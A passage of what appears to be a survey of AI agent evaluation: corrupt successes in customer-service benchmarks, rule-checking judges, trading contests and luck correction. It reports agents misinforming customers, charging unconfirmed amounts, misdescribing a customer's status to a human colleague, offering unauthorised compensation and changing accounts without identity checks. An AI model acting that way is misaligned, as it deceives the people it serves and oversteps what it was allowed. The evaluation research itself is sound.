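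Their data could provide a first test of whether lucky passes are harder to repeat. The 1,815 runs amount to almost five per model per task, so for each task that some models passed by luck and others more tidily, someone could check whether the models with lucky passes succeeded less often in their remaining runs. The comparison would have to stay within a task, because ten tasks account for 63% of the lucky passes. It would not show whether the habits behind lucky passes cause failures on unfamiliar tasks.

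Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that disorderly behaviour often recurs when the same model attempts the same task. They took 153 cases in which SWE-agent had gone in circles, got stuck in one phase or departed from its instructions, and ran each three more times. In 86 cases, the problem returned in at least two of the three reruns. These were mostly tasks that the agents failed, so the result is weak evidence about lucky passes.

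Liu and colleagues then reran the 86 cases with a monitor that warned the agent when it began to loop or skip a phase, and sometimes undid its last step. The share of tasks solved rose from about 10% to 22%. The comparison favours the monitor, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that better process causes better results. Without the monitor, a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in every rerun that showed the problem, but the monitored runs were not held to that rule.

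The remaining evidence comes from training models on selected runs. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) ranks 155,144 successful coding runs by signs of an orderly process, such as whether the agent's actions matched its stated intentions. Models trained on the highest-ranked runs solved more of SWE-bench Verified than models trained on random or low-ranked ones. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a similar experiment with agents that use tools for everyday tasks. An 80-billion-parameter model reached a pass^3 of 30 when trained on the 5,000 runs with the highest process scores in a pool of about 20,000, and 22 when trained on 5,000 random successes.

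These experiments support the advice not to treat all passing runs as equally good training examples. They are weaker evidence about leaderboards, since a model may learn more from an orderly run because it is easier to imitate, even if the agent that produced a messier run would succeed just as reliably next time.

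## Checking successful runs against the rules

A customer-service agent works under a written policy, so an evaluator can compare its run with that policy directly. AgentLens has to infer good practice from other successful runs because nobody writes down exactly how a programmer must find a bug.

### Reads, writes and messages

Cao and colleagues developed Procedure-Aware Evaluation (PAE) to find corrupt successes. They divide an agent's actions into reads (looking something up), writes (changing a record) and messages to the customer. Evaluators who check logs usually look at whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. Because PAE counts messages as actions, it can also check whether the agent told the customer the truth.

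Four of its checks compare the agent's messages and actions with each other, with the policy and with the tools' responses. Suppose a customer wants to move a $200 flight to another day. Under the policy, the change costs $50, and the agent must get the customer's confirmation first.

| Check | What the judge compares | A violation in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Messages and tool responses | Telling the customer the fare was $150 |
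| Policy faithfulness | Messages and policy | Telling the customer the change is free |
| Policy compliance | Actions and policy | Changing the flight before the customer confirms |
| Execution consistency | Messages and actions | Announcing a change that the agent never made |

GPT-5 judges each run by reading the policy, the reference solution and the whole transcript, then scoring each check 1 or 0. These checks include the gate's other two conditions, that the agent respects the customer's wishes and answers direct questions. GPT-5 also scores tone, use of the right account and protection of personal data, but all three models passed those checks every time, so adding them to the gate would not have changed any score.

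### From full reward to zero

In one airline task, a customer named Omar Rossi has a basic-economy ticket from Newark to Chicago in another man's name. He wants to upgrade it to economy, put it in his own name and add three checked bags. The model Mistral-Large-3 found the right reservation among his four. Without looking up the economy fare, it told him that he had paid $131, the new price would be about $200, and he would owe the $69 difference.

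Rossi agreed to pay $69 from his gift card. The agent made the change, and the system charged the card $209. The agent then added the bags, which were free for a Gold member, and changed the name.

τ-bench gave the run full reward because the final database had the right cabin, passenger, bags and payment method. The task did not require any particular text in the replies. Under PAE, the run failed on data faithfulness, on respect for the customer's wishes and on policy compliance, since the agent had charged an amount that he never confirmed. Its gated result was therefore 0.

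That violation is clear, but other parts of the verdict are doubtful. Cao and colleagues consider the $131 invented because the record shows a payment of $161. Yet the system charged $209 for new flights costing $340, which is the correct difference if the old flights cost $131. The other $30 may have paid for something such as insurance. Cao and colleagues also write that the customer left believing he had paid $69 extra, although the agent's next message gave the $209 figure. Neither doubt changes the result, because one violation is enough to disqualify the run.

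### Three models before and after gating

Cao and colleagues ran Mistral-Large-3, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, four times on each task:

| Domain and model | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
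| Retail, Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

In the retail tasks, Mistral led Kimi by 7 points before gating and trailed it by 11 points afterwards. In the airline tasks, Kimi was already ahead and also had the smaller corrupt share, so the order stayed the same. GPT-5 came first throughout.

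Kimi's gated lead in retail is unlikely to be due to chance. With four runs of about 115 tasks, the 11-point lead is about four standard errors if all the runs are independent, and about two if the four runs of each task always have the same result. Mistral's original lead is less secure, because it is only between one and two standard errors.

GPT-5's violations mostly occurred in some runs of a task but not others. It had at least one clean success on 87% of the retail tasks, but four clean successes on only 24%. Mistral had at least one clean success on only 36%, so a retry would not have helped on most tasks.

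The models also tended to break different rules. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was a disallowed action or decision, such as offering compensation without authority. Kimi most often misdescribed the policy, in one case by inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation. Mistral most often got data wrong, for instance by quoting a total of $282 instead of the $542 implied by the tool results.

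Some of these mistakes could cause harm after the conversation. In one run, a customer complained about a delay and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which showed regular membership, but described her as a Gold member in its summary for the human colleague taking over. The colleague might well have given her compensation on that basis. The database had not changed, so GPT-5 received full reward.

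### How much judge error the reversal could survive

GPT-5 was both one of the models tested and the judge. It may have missed more violations in its own runs, so its 27% could be too low. This bias cannot explain the reversal in retail, which involved the other two models. It probably does not explain GPT-5's first place there either, because GPT-5's gated score would fall to Kimi's only if the judge had missed a violation in more than half of the GPT-5 successes it marked clean.

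Cao and colleagues manually checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's findings and confirmed 134 of them, or 89%. For two kinds of violation that involve an unnecessary or forbidden action, they also used a program to look for actions outside the reference solution, and it supported about 90% of the findings. The program's check shows only that the agent did something extra, not that the extra step was wrong.

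They also reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on 94% to 95% of them. This check was the more thorough one, but it covered the airline tasks, where the models' ranking did not change. The retail reversal would disappear only if about 21% of Mistral's disqualifications were mistaken and none of Kimi's were. That is about twice the highest error rate found in any of the checks.

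These checks started from violations the judge had reported, so they do not show how many it missed. Missed violations would make the true corrupt shares higher. They could undo the reversal only if the judge had missed a violation in about 41% of Kimi's clean retail successes and none in Mistral's.

People can apply the rules unevenly too. In another airline task, Sophia Taylor has a family emergency and wants to cancel a ticket that does not qualify for cancellation. GPT-5 and Mistral both told her she could not add insurance after booking. In their case notes, Cao and colleagues call this statement correct in GPT-5's run but a made-up restriction in Mistral's. Both runs had other violations, so the inconsistency did not affect either result, but it would have decided the score of a run with no other fault.

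### Unequal violations, equal penalties

A pass-or-fail gate leaves out the rest of those two conversations. GPT-5 refused every request the policy ruled out, then offered Taylor a new booking with accurate prices. Its one real violation was transferring her to a human after she had asked it not to. It also failed to make the new booking, but only because the simulated customer confirmed it and ended the conversation in the same message.

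Mistral promised to cancel the ticket and send her a $100 certificate that she was not entitled to. It also offered her a flight it had made up, for an extra $20. The conversation ended before it could do any of this. Both runs left the database unchanged and got full reward, but a gated score of 0. If GPT-5 had managed to make the new booking, τ-bench would have failed the run, because the reference solution allows no change to the database.

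In retail, Kimi would still overtake Mistral under the graded penalty described earlier, which deducts the same share of a success's credit for every violation, if that share exceeded about 39%. A shop that considers most violations minor could reasonably still prefer Mistral. Giving all violations the same weight is crude, because Mistral's may be more or less serious than Kimi's on average.

### A rule that almost every run broke

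*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract explicit requirements from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. For the airline agent, this produced 68 rules about its replies and 36 about the order of its actions. Further model calls compare each run with these rules and with a plan the model wrote for the task, and give scores from 0 to 100. The whole check costs about two cents per run.

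AgentPex checked 424 runs from τ²-bench by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Claude had 58 runs with a perfect reward, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%), a higher share than PAE found for any model.

Claude broke one rule 449 times, out of 723 violations in total. The rule forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. These breaches apparently occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 runs. If so, at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs contained one. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many perfect runs would still have a violation without this rule.

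In one of the perfect runs, a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to find and cancel any duplicates. Claude cancelled the right two, and the system recorded the refunds. AgentPex scored the run 85. It found four messages that combined text with a tool call and four subjective or overly polite remarks, including one that the customer's itinerary now made more sense. It also marked Claude down for not looking up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. That step is sensible, since a tool call can fail silently, but it came from the model's plan and not from the extracted rules.

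Some breaches may be reasonable shortcuts. Claude sometimes did sums itself instead of using the required calculator, as when it correctly added $248 and $259. Sharma and colleagues ask how developers should separate rules that an agent must obey from advice that it may ignore. They also warn that alerting developers to every minor lapse will cause alert fatigue.

Counting breaches can also favour the agent with the more dangerous habit. GPT-4.1 combined text with a tool call 29 times, while o4-mini never did. This helps explain why o4-mini scored highest for following the required order of actions (80.6, against 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude). But o4-mini was the only one of the three that changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times.

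AgentPex divides violations into three levels of severity. For rules about the order of actions, however, its instructions to the judge define a severe violation as one in which the tool call succeeded anyway. Taken literally, this definition makes sending a polite sentence along with a successful lookup as severe as changing an account for an unidentified caller.

Claude had the highest average reward of the three models and the lowest overall AgentPex score. However, the rewards can't be used to judge which model is better at the tasks, because Sharma and colleagues selected the runs so that about 35% of each model's would be successes.

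### How the choice of rules sets the rate

The share of corrupt successes depends heavily on the rules, even for the same runs. Of the 120 airline runs in which GPT-5 succeeded, 32 failed at least one of PAE's six checks. According to the breakdown by Cao and colleagues, only 13 of them involved a breach of policy compliance. The others had different faults, such as a false statement or an unanswered question. The same calculation for the other models gives:

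| Rules | Model | Successful runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| PAE, policy compliance only | GPT-5 | 11% |
| PAE, policy compliance only | Kimi | 15% |
| PAE, policy compliance only | Mistral | 29% |
| PAE, all six checks | GPT-5 | 27% |
| PAE, all six checks | Kimi | 38% |
| PAE, all six checks | Mistral | 78% |
| AgentPex, all its checks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% |

The last row comes from a different model and a different selection of runs, so it does not show that Claude behaves worse than Mistral. An airline that worries mainly about unauthorised refunds could use the narrow PAE rate, while one that is also responsible for what its agents tell customers needs the wider one. GPT-5 ranks first on these tasks and Mistral last under either set of rules, so the choice of rules affects the ranking here much less than it affects the rate.

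### Forbidden actions and the evidence for them

*Claw-Eval* has a much shorter list of offences, with 125 rules covering 86 of its 300 tasks. Each rule forbids an action unless a stated condition holds. For example, the agent must not close a ticket while the problem remains unsolved or delete a calendar event that the request did not cover. A program looks for violations in the agent's tool calls and in the simulated services' own logs, so the evidence does not depend on the agent's account. A single violation sets the score to 0.

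The program found 96 such violations in more than 6,300 runs by 14 models. The rate is low partly because most of the tasks have no forbidden actions. The developers give no ranking without the safety rule, but with so few violations, the rule could have reordered only models whose scores were already close.

The penalty is as blunt as PAE's. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, and the contact list contains three people named Zhang. An agent that writes to one of them without asking which one is meant gets a 0, and nine of the 14 models made this mistake in all three attempts. Someone who saw only the finished email might see nothing wrong. Writing to the wrong colleague about a meeting is usually a small embarrassment, yet it gets the same score as an unauthorised payment. The developers argue that an agent which takes even one forbidden,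 irreversible action is not ready for partial use. They record the type of each violation, so others can apply graded penalties without rerunning the agents.

The study also tested whether a language model could find the violations by reading. Gemini 3 Flash received the whole conversation, every tool call and the grader's source code, but not the services' logs or the final state of the files. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that the program had found in runs by five models, and 37 of 96 (39%) across all 14 models. Two human reviewers, who did not know which method had flagged a case, agreed with the program on all 12 misses from the five-model test. The reviewers applied the same task rules as the program, so their agreement shows that it applied the rules correctly, but not that the rules are good.

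The judge saw most of the trajectory, although *Claw-Eval* presents the result as a failure of grading that ignores the trajectory. When the developers added the complete logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms in 50 clean runs. The program did better because it tested an exact condition every time, while the judge sometimes produced reasons to excuse the agent. The test did not include a grader that saw only the final output, which would probably have missed more, since acting before the customer confirms often leaves no trace in that output.

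PAE also relies on a model to apply rules by reading. GPT-5 may be better at this than Gemini 3 Flash, but the result is a reason to suspect that PAE's corrupt shares are too low. Evaluators could reduce the problem by using a program to check every rule they can state exactly, such as that the amount charged must equal the amount the customer confirmed, and using a model only for questions of meaning.

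### What counts as a pass

When an agent has broken no safety rule, *Claw-Eval* calculates its score as

score = 0.8 · completion + 0.2 · recovery

where recovery is the share of tool types hit by an artificial error that the agent later got to work. The main results involve no artificial errors, so every agent gets the full 0.2. A pass mark of 0.75 therefore requires a completion score of only (0.75 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.69.

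Changing the two weights moves this hidden pass mark. With equal weights, an agent needs a completion score of only 0.50, and the pass^3 ranking on general office tasks has a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the published one. If only completion counts, an agent needs 0.75, and the correlation is 0.93. In the pass-mark test described earlier, the equivalent pass marks, 0.60 and 0.80, gave almost the same correlations (0.80 and 0.93). For pass^3, the developers' two robustness tests therefore largely measure the same effect, that of changing the completion score needed to pass. Rankings by average score don't use a pass mark, and their correlation with the published rankings stays at or above 0.93 when the weights change.

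The top-ranked model depends on which of these scores is used. Over the 199 tasks that all 14 models attempted, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 on pass^3 by 70.4% to 67.8%, a difference of about five tasks, but Sonnet leads on average score by 81.4% to 80.4%.

Artificial errors can reveal differences between models that otherwise score alike. Without added errors, GLM-5 Turbo and Gemini 3.1 Pro have similar pass^3 scores on the general tasks, at 57.1% and 55.9%. When the developers raised the chance of a fault in each call to a simulated service to 60%, Gemini's performance fell nearly twice as much as GLM's. Across the three models in the main test, pass^3 fell by up to 24 points while pass@3 hardly changed.

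## Trading contests and other one-off live rankings

A live trading contest gives every agent the same starting capital and ranks the agents by profit. A weak test can't inflate the score, and outsiders can often check the balances. But an evaluator can't repeat last month's market for a second attempt or for a model released next year, whereas they can give a coding agent the same bug ten times.

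The agents also share one market, so their results depend on the same few events. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 3,505 accounts traded memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies) for 21 days. In one hour, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same coin. The median account lost about half its money, and 16% made a profit. Every account ran on the same language model, so differences in rank would have come only from users' instructions and settings, and from luck.

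Ranking agents by profit rewards risk-taking as well as judgement. In a rising market, an agent that borrows to buy more will earn more than an equally good agent that doesn't. On a second platform that Barton and colleagues studied, how much an agent borrowed depended largely on its user's settings, and the typical agent borrowed as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones. Agents that chased rising prices at the highest trading frequency held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations, in which the platform closes a position because its losses have used up too much of the deposit.

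### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by Nof1, a company that mainly makes software for building trading agents. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules of the first season. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, using the exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts let a trader bet on a price rising or falling, with borrowed money if desired. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. It could then open, hold or close a position. All six models had the same instructions and the same goal of maximising profit.

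The season lasted about 17 days and ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

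Nof1's founder announced that Qwen had pulled ahead only at the very end, as ForkLog reports.

A trade that Nof1 published in full shows how much could depend on one bet. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude bought about $67,000 worth of bitcoin. It also placed an order to sell if the price fell by about 1.5%, which would have cost it a tenth of the account. Bitcoin rose 2.6% in less than 16 hours, and the position gained $1,756, slightly more than the $1,742 that separated first place from second at the end of the season. Claude's total return was then 23%, a little above Qwen's eventual winning return, but two weeks later Claude had lost 42% of its starting capital.

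Nof1 did not claim that the result was statistically significant. While the season was still running, it warned that early successes might be luck and listed the short period, the small sample and possible bias from the prompt among the contest's flaws. It did not intend to name a permanent best model from one run. The ranking had changed from run to run in trials before the launch.

The models' habits were more stable. Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's, and Claude hardly ever bet on prices falling. Six agents in one market are too few to show whether Qwen won because it took more risk, as the theory of large contests would predict. GPT-5's result seems to count against that explanation, since it took much smaller positions and finished last.

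In early trials, the agents traded too often and lost their small gains to fees. Nof1 responded with rules that allowed borrowed money and encouraged fewer, larger positions. This was a sensible way to reduce fees, but it made each agent's result depend on fewer bets.

A follow-up, Season 1.5, began in November with $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that Grok 4.20 won, with an average gain of 12% and a profit in all four of the season's competitions. GPT-5.1 came second. These were newer versions of the two models that had finished last a few weeks earlier. Both the models and the market had changed, so nobody can tell how much of this reversal was luck. The four competitions also took place within about two weeks, so the same price movements could have helped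 Grok in all of them, which makes its four profits weaker evidence of skill than four independent results would be.

According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, considers most public trading contests for AI agents too short and noisy to support firm conclusions. The article suggests that these contests may be short because they mostly lose money.

A longer test has a similar problem. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 days on US stocks and on Polymarket, where people bet on events. It concluded that a high rating on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, does not imply better trading results. This may well be true, but a very noisy score correlates weakly with almost anything, so the correlation could be weak even if the more highly rated models were better traders.

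### Taking the market out of a return

Investors use return attribution to separate what a portfolio earned by following the market from what it earned in other ways. Suppose an agent gains 12% while the market rises 10%. The agent's exposure to the market, called beta, is 1.1, which means that its portfolio tends to move 1.1% for every 1% move in the market. Then

alpha = return − beta × market return = 12% − 1.1 × 10% = 1%

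The market explains 11 percentage points of the gain. The remaining 1 point, called alpha, may come from skill in choosing what to buy or from luck.

Suppose a second agent gains 15% with a beta of 1.6, which gives it an alpha of −1%. It leads the first agent by 3 percentage points on profit but trails it by 2 on alpha. If the market had fallen 10% and both alphas had stayed the same, the first agent would have lost 10% and the second 17%, so the market's direction alone would have reversed their order on profit.

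Analysts usually estimate alpha and beta from daily returns after subtracting what cash would have earned. They also usually account for other common sources of return, such as favouring fast-growing companies or recent winners. If they didn't, an agent that bought whatever had just gone up might seem skilled at picking stocks.

Estimates of alpha are imprecise even after about a year of trading, when the typical standard error is 7.2 percentage points (Wang, 2026, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*). A one-year estimate would therefore have to exceed about 14% to be statistically significant. An agent with a true alpha of 5% a year would need about eight years of similar trading for that alpha to equal two standard errors, so a 17-day contest is far too short to detect it.

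### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Since a live market can't be rerun, Wang replayed recorded ones. One problem with replays is that news can reach the agent too early. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a company's stock after good headlines and bets against it after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when it could trade at the closing price on a headline's date, even if the headline came out that evening. It lost 0.07% when it had to wait for the next opening after publication.

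Models may also have memorised past stock movements. Without any market data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks had moved during short periods of 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. Wang therefore showed each headline only after its publication time, and ran each period both with real names and with disguised ones.

Six models traded 56 large US companies, deciding after every fifth trading day and holding at most ten stocks. These are the average returns in the disguised runs, with each model's rank in brackets:

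| Model | 2026 (market +12.1%) | 2022 (market −18.6%) | 2020 (market +17.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% (1st) | +0.4% (2nd) | +25.4% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (2nd) | −3.7% (4th) | +0.9% (6th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% (3rd) | −5.3% (5th) | +16.9% (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (4th) | −8.4% (6th) | +13.7% (3rd) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% (5th) | +1.4% (1st) | +7.4% (5th) |
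| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% (6th) | −1.6% (3rd) | +10.6% (4th) |

Haiku 5.5 would have won a contest held in 2022, when the market fell, because its beta of 0.01 meant it had almost no exposure to the market. It came fifth in both rising markets. Sonnet did well in all three periods, but it had only one disguised run in each, and it may have remembered two of those periods.

None of the 91 runs, disguised or not, had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and other common factors accounted for 78% of the return, measured by the absolute size of its parts. The lack of a significant alpha in a single run means little because the standard error is so large. The average alpha across all the runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which leaves very little room for skill shared by these agents. One of the models could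 still be exceptional, since the three Claude models made few runs.

Two runs of the same model over the same period with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average. Runs with the same seed differed by about as much. If returns are normally distributed, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 1.5 points more than Gemini. With this much noise, a contest with one run of each would have put Gemini ahead about four times in ten, even in the same market.

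Wang also scored the individual decisions. For each of 9,101 trades, a program replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector 1,000 times, keeping the day and whether it was a purchase or a sale. An agent with no skill would land at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the agents' runs landed at the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, so the agents showed no clear tendency towards good decisions.

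The real and random trades happen on the same days, which removes most of the effect of the market's direction. The comparison also removes any credit for knowing when to own stocks at all, but the agents showed little sign of that skill in 2020. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March bottom, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

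### Masked companies on the Chinese market

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further in hiding the past from the models. Its benchmark, KTD-FIN, covers the 300 large companies in China's CSI300 index. It replaces company codes and calendar dates with aliases, both in the instructions and in everything the agent's research tools return. A company keeps its alias throughout a run and gets a new one in the next. The underlying returns and volatilities stay the same.

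To test the mask, Zhu and colleagues gave ten models 200 masked samples and asked them to identify the company and the date. No model's first guess was the right company more than 3.0% of the time. No model got both the company (within five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) more than 1.5% of the time.

Masking the stock codes clearly changed how agents explained their trades. With real codes, the model Step-3.5-Flash bought the distiller Kweichow Moutai partly because it was the "liquor leader", although the benchmark had supplied only prices, volumes and figures derived from them. With aliases, it cited recent returns and low volatility instead. Its median return with research tools over a set of short test periods hardly changed, at −2.1% with real codes and −1.8% with aliases. Memory influenced this model's choices, but there is no sign that it improved returns.

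Ten models then traded the masked market from January 2024 to April 2026. Zhu and colleagues split each day's return into a part common to all stocks, a part due to styles such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder that they attribute to stock selection. The averages for six of the ten models, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Total | Selection | Style | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3 | −0.7 | 29.2 | 41.8 |
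| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 53.3 | −4.7 | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | +0.2 | 16.6 | 35.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.6 | −7.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9 | −14.9 | 11.8 | 40.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | 22.0 | 32.1 |

Only Claude had a positive selection component, and it was close to zero. Qwen's 70% gain came entirely from the market and from style, but a buyer who saw it might think the model was good at choosing companies.

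Most of the unearned credit was shared by all ten models, so it reordered few of them. The common and style parts together added between 47 and 71 points to each model's return, while the selection part differed by 78 points between the highest and lowest models. Only 3 of the 45 pairs of models change places when the ranking uses selection instead of total return.

Zhu and colleagues describe the two rankings as sharply different, but they compare the selection ranking with a separate table of total returns, which uses the median run instead of the average. GPT-5.5 is second in that table and sixth on selection. It is fifth by average return, so most of its drop comes from how the runs were combined.

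### The winner that finished 5 of 26 rounds

Another common correction is the Sharpe ratio, which divides an agent's average return above that of cash by the standard deviation of its returns and scales the result to a year. An agent that doubles its bets doubles both the average excess return and the standard deviation, so its ratio stays the same. The ratio does not correct for missing data.

In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) had five models manage portfolios of large US companies for 26 two-week rounds, from June 2025 to June 2026. Each model worked in two scaffolds, a committee with fixed roles and a single agent that organised its own work. Qwen3-235b in the committee had a Sharpe ratio of 9.82, and the next best entry had 3.21. Qwen also beat all eight simple comparison strategies.

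Qwen had completed only 5 of the 26 rounds. The others failed because it kept calling the same analysis tools until it ran out of context. In seven attempts at the full year, it never got beyond ten rounds. The score didn't include the failed rounds. Over the five it finished, Qwen gained 13.1%, a pace of about 90% a year. In the single-agent scaffold, the same model completed every round in all five of its runs, but it gained an average of 12.6% over the year and had the lowest Sharpe ratio of the ten entries, 1.20.

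Publishing the number of completed rounds beside the score would have exposed this error. The order of the remaining entries is harder to settle. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 3.21 and DeepSeek 2.99, each averaged over five runs. Qu and Chen measured a standard deviation of 0.42 between runs of one configuration. If these two models' runs vary as much, the difference of 0.22 is less than one standard error.

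The year was also an easy one for investors, with the US market up 27%. The Gemini agent in the committee had about the same Sharpe ratio as a fund that tracks the market, and its largest fall from a peak was 4.1%, compared with the fund's 8.9%, but its return was slightly lower. Qu and Chen argue that ranking by return in such a year penalises prudence. That is plausible, but results from a year without a crash can't show how much the prudence was worth.

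### What poker can do that markets can't

Poker players win and lose by luck too, and poker researchers can remove much of that luck from a score. Their method, AIVAT, needs the probability of each chance event and a rough estimate of what each possible outcome is worth to the player. The adjusted score is

adjusted winnings = winnings − Σ (value after the actual card − average value over all possible cards)

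with one term for each chance event. A player who gets a good card loses some credit for it, and one who gets a bad card is compensated.

Suppose all the betting is over and one card is still to come. A player wins a $440 pot if that card is one of 9 among the 44 unseen cards, and otherwise gets nothing. On average, the player gets 9/44 of the pot, or $90. Suppose the evaluator poorly estimates the hand's value at $352 after a good card and $0 after a bad one, which averages $72 over the 44 cards. The adjusted score is then 440 − (352 − 72) = $160 after a good card and 0 − (0 − 72) = $72 after a bad one.

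The probability-weighted average of $160 and $72 is still exactly $90, but the standard deviation is a fifth of what it was, so the evaluator needs one twenty-fifth as many such hands for the same precision. A better estimate would reduce the standard deviation further. AIVAT can also correct for a player's own random choices in the same way if the evaluator knows the player's strategy, as with a program that bluffs a fixed share of the time.

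AIVAT's corrections average zero even when its value estimates are bad, so they don't change which player is expected to win and only help the evaluator find out sooner. Subtracting the market's contribution from a trading return can change which agent is expected to rank first, because markets tend to rise and the amount subtracted doesn't average zero. If investors can expect the market to gain 8%, the agent with a beta of 1.1 and an alpha of 1% has an expected return of 9.8%, and the one with a beta of 1.6 and an alpha of −1% has an expected return of 11.8%. The second agent should earn more, but it ranks lower on alpha. Alpha is a better guide to which agent picks better investments, but it doesn't measure profit.

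AIVAT depends on known odds, such as a 9 in 44 chance of drawing a winning card. Nobody knows the probability that bitcoin will rise tomorrow, and judging it is a large part of a trader's skill. Suppose a price will rise or fall by 10%, and the true chance of a rise is 60%. An agent that recognises this and buys has an expected gain of 2%. An evaluator who assumes even odds would subtract 10 points from the agent's result after a rise and add 10 after a fall, so the adjusted result would always be zero. An agent that bet on a fall would also get zero, so the correction would remove the effect of skill as well as luck.

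Evaluators can still reduce the noise that comes from the agents themselves. They can save the information an agent had at one moment, ask several models for a decision many times, and value all the answers at the prices that followed. Barton and colleagues used a similar method to replay 416 situations from live trading to several leading models. They found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of the models' decisions, although some models repeated their choices far more consistently than others. This comparison is fairer than a contest because every model faced the same situations. But asking the models again doesn't reduce the noise that comes from the market, because the prices after each moment moved in only one of the many ways they could have.

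## Tests of the replacement metrics

Process-aware and reliability-aware scores remove some of the unearned credit in a pass rate, but they can introduce new errors. A judge may misread a trajectory, and developers can tune an agent to a process score just as they can to a pass rate.

### The case for grading outcomes

Many experienced evaluators would rather keep grading results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) advises that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Anthropic's engineers found that the common instinct to check for certain tool calls in a certain order leads to tests that are too rigid, because agents regularly solve tasks in valid ways that the designers did not foresee. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide for developers of coding agents, gives similar advice for complex tasks.

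A process rule can also turn one designer's habits into a standard. Suppose a designer always reads a function's tests before editing it and makes that a condition of success. An agent that understands the function from its code alone then loses credit for a correct repair.

Outcomes also take less work to check. A judge of trajectories may have to read a hundred steps, and someone has to check the judge. An evaluator worried about luck could instead put that effort into more tasks and more runs. Google recommends tracking pass rates over large batches of runs because single runs are noisy.

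However, averaging removes only the errors that vary from run to run. In the earlier example of grader error, agent D's true success rate was 5 points higher than C's, but the grader accepted 20% of C's wrong results and only 5% of D's. Adding tasks makes the wrong ranking more likely. C finishes first about 81% of the time if each agent attempts 500 tasks once, and 99.7% of the time with 5,000 tasks.

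Anthropic reports one such error, which METR found in its time-horizon benchmark. Several tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions lost credit and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal. Repeating the runs would have penalised the same models again. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench before a researcher found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive scaffold.

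Evaluators can fix faults like these without a process metric, but they can't make an outcome grader detect a skipped identity check, because the final database may look the same either way. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent therefore checks the final records and also requires a call that verifies the customer's identity and a refund of no more than $100. The agent's employer imposes these rules as part of the job, so the case for grading only outcomes is weak here, though it is strong against rules about method, such as a preferred order for reading files.

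### How accurate the judges are

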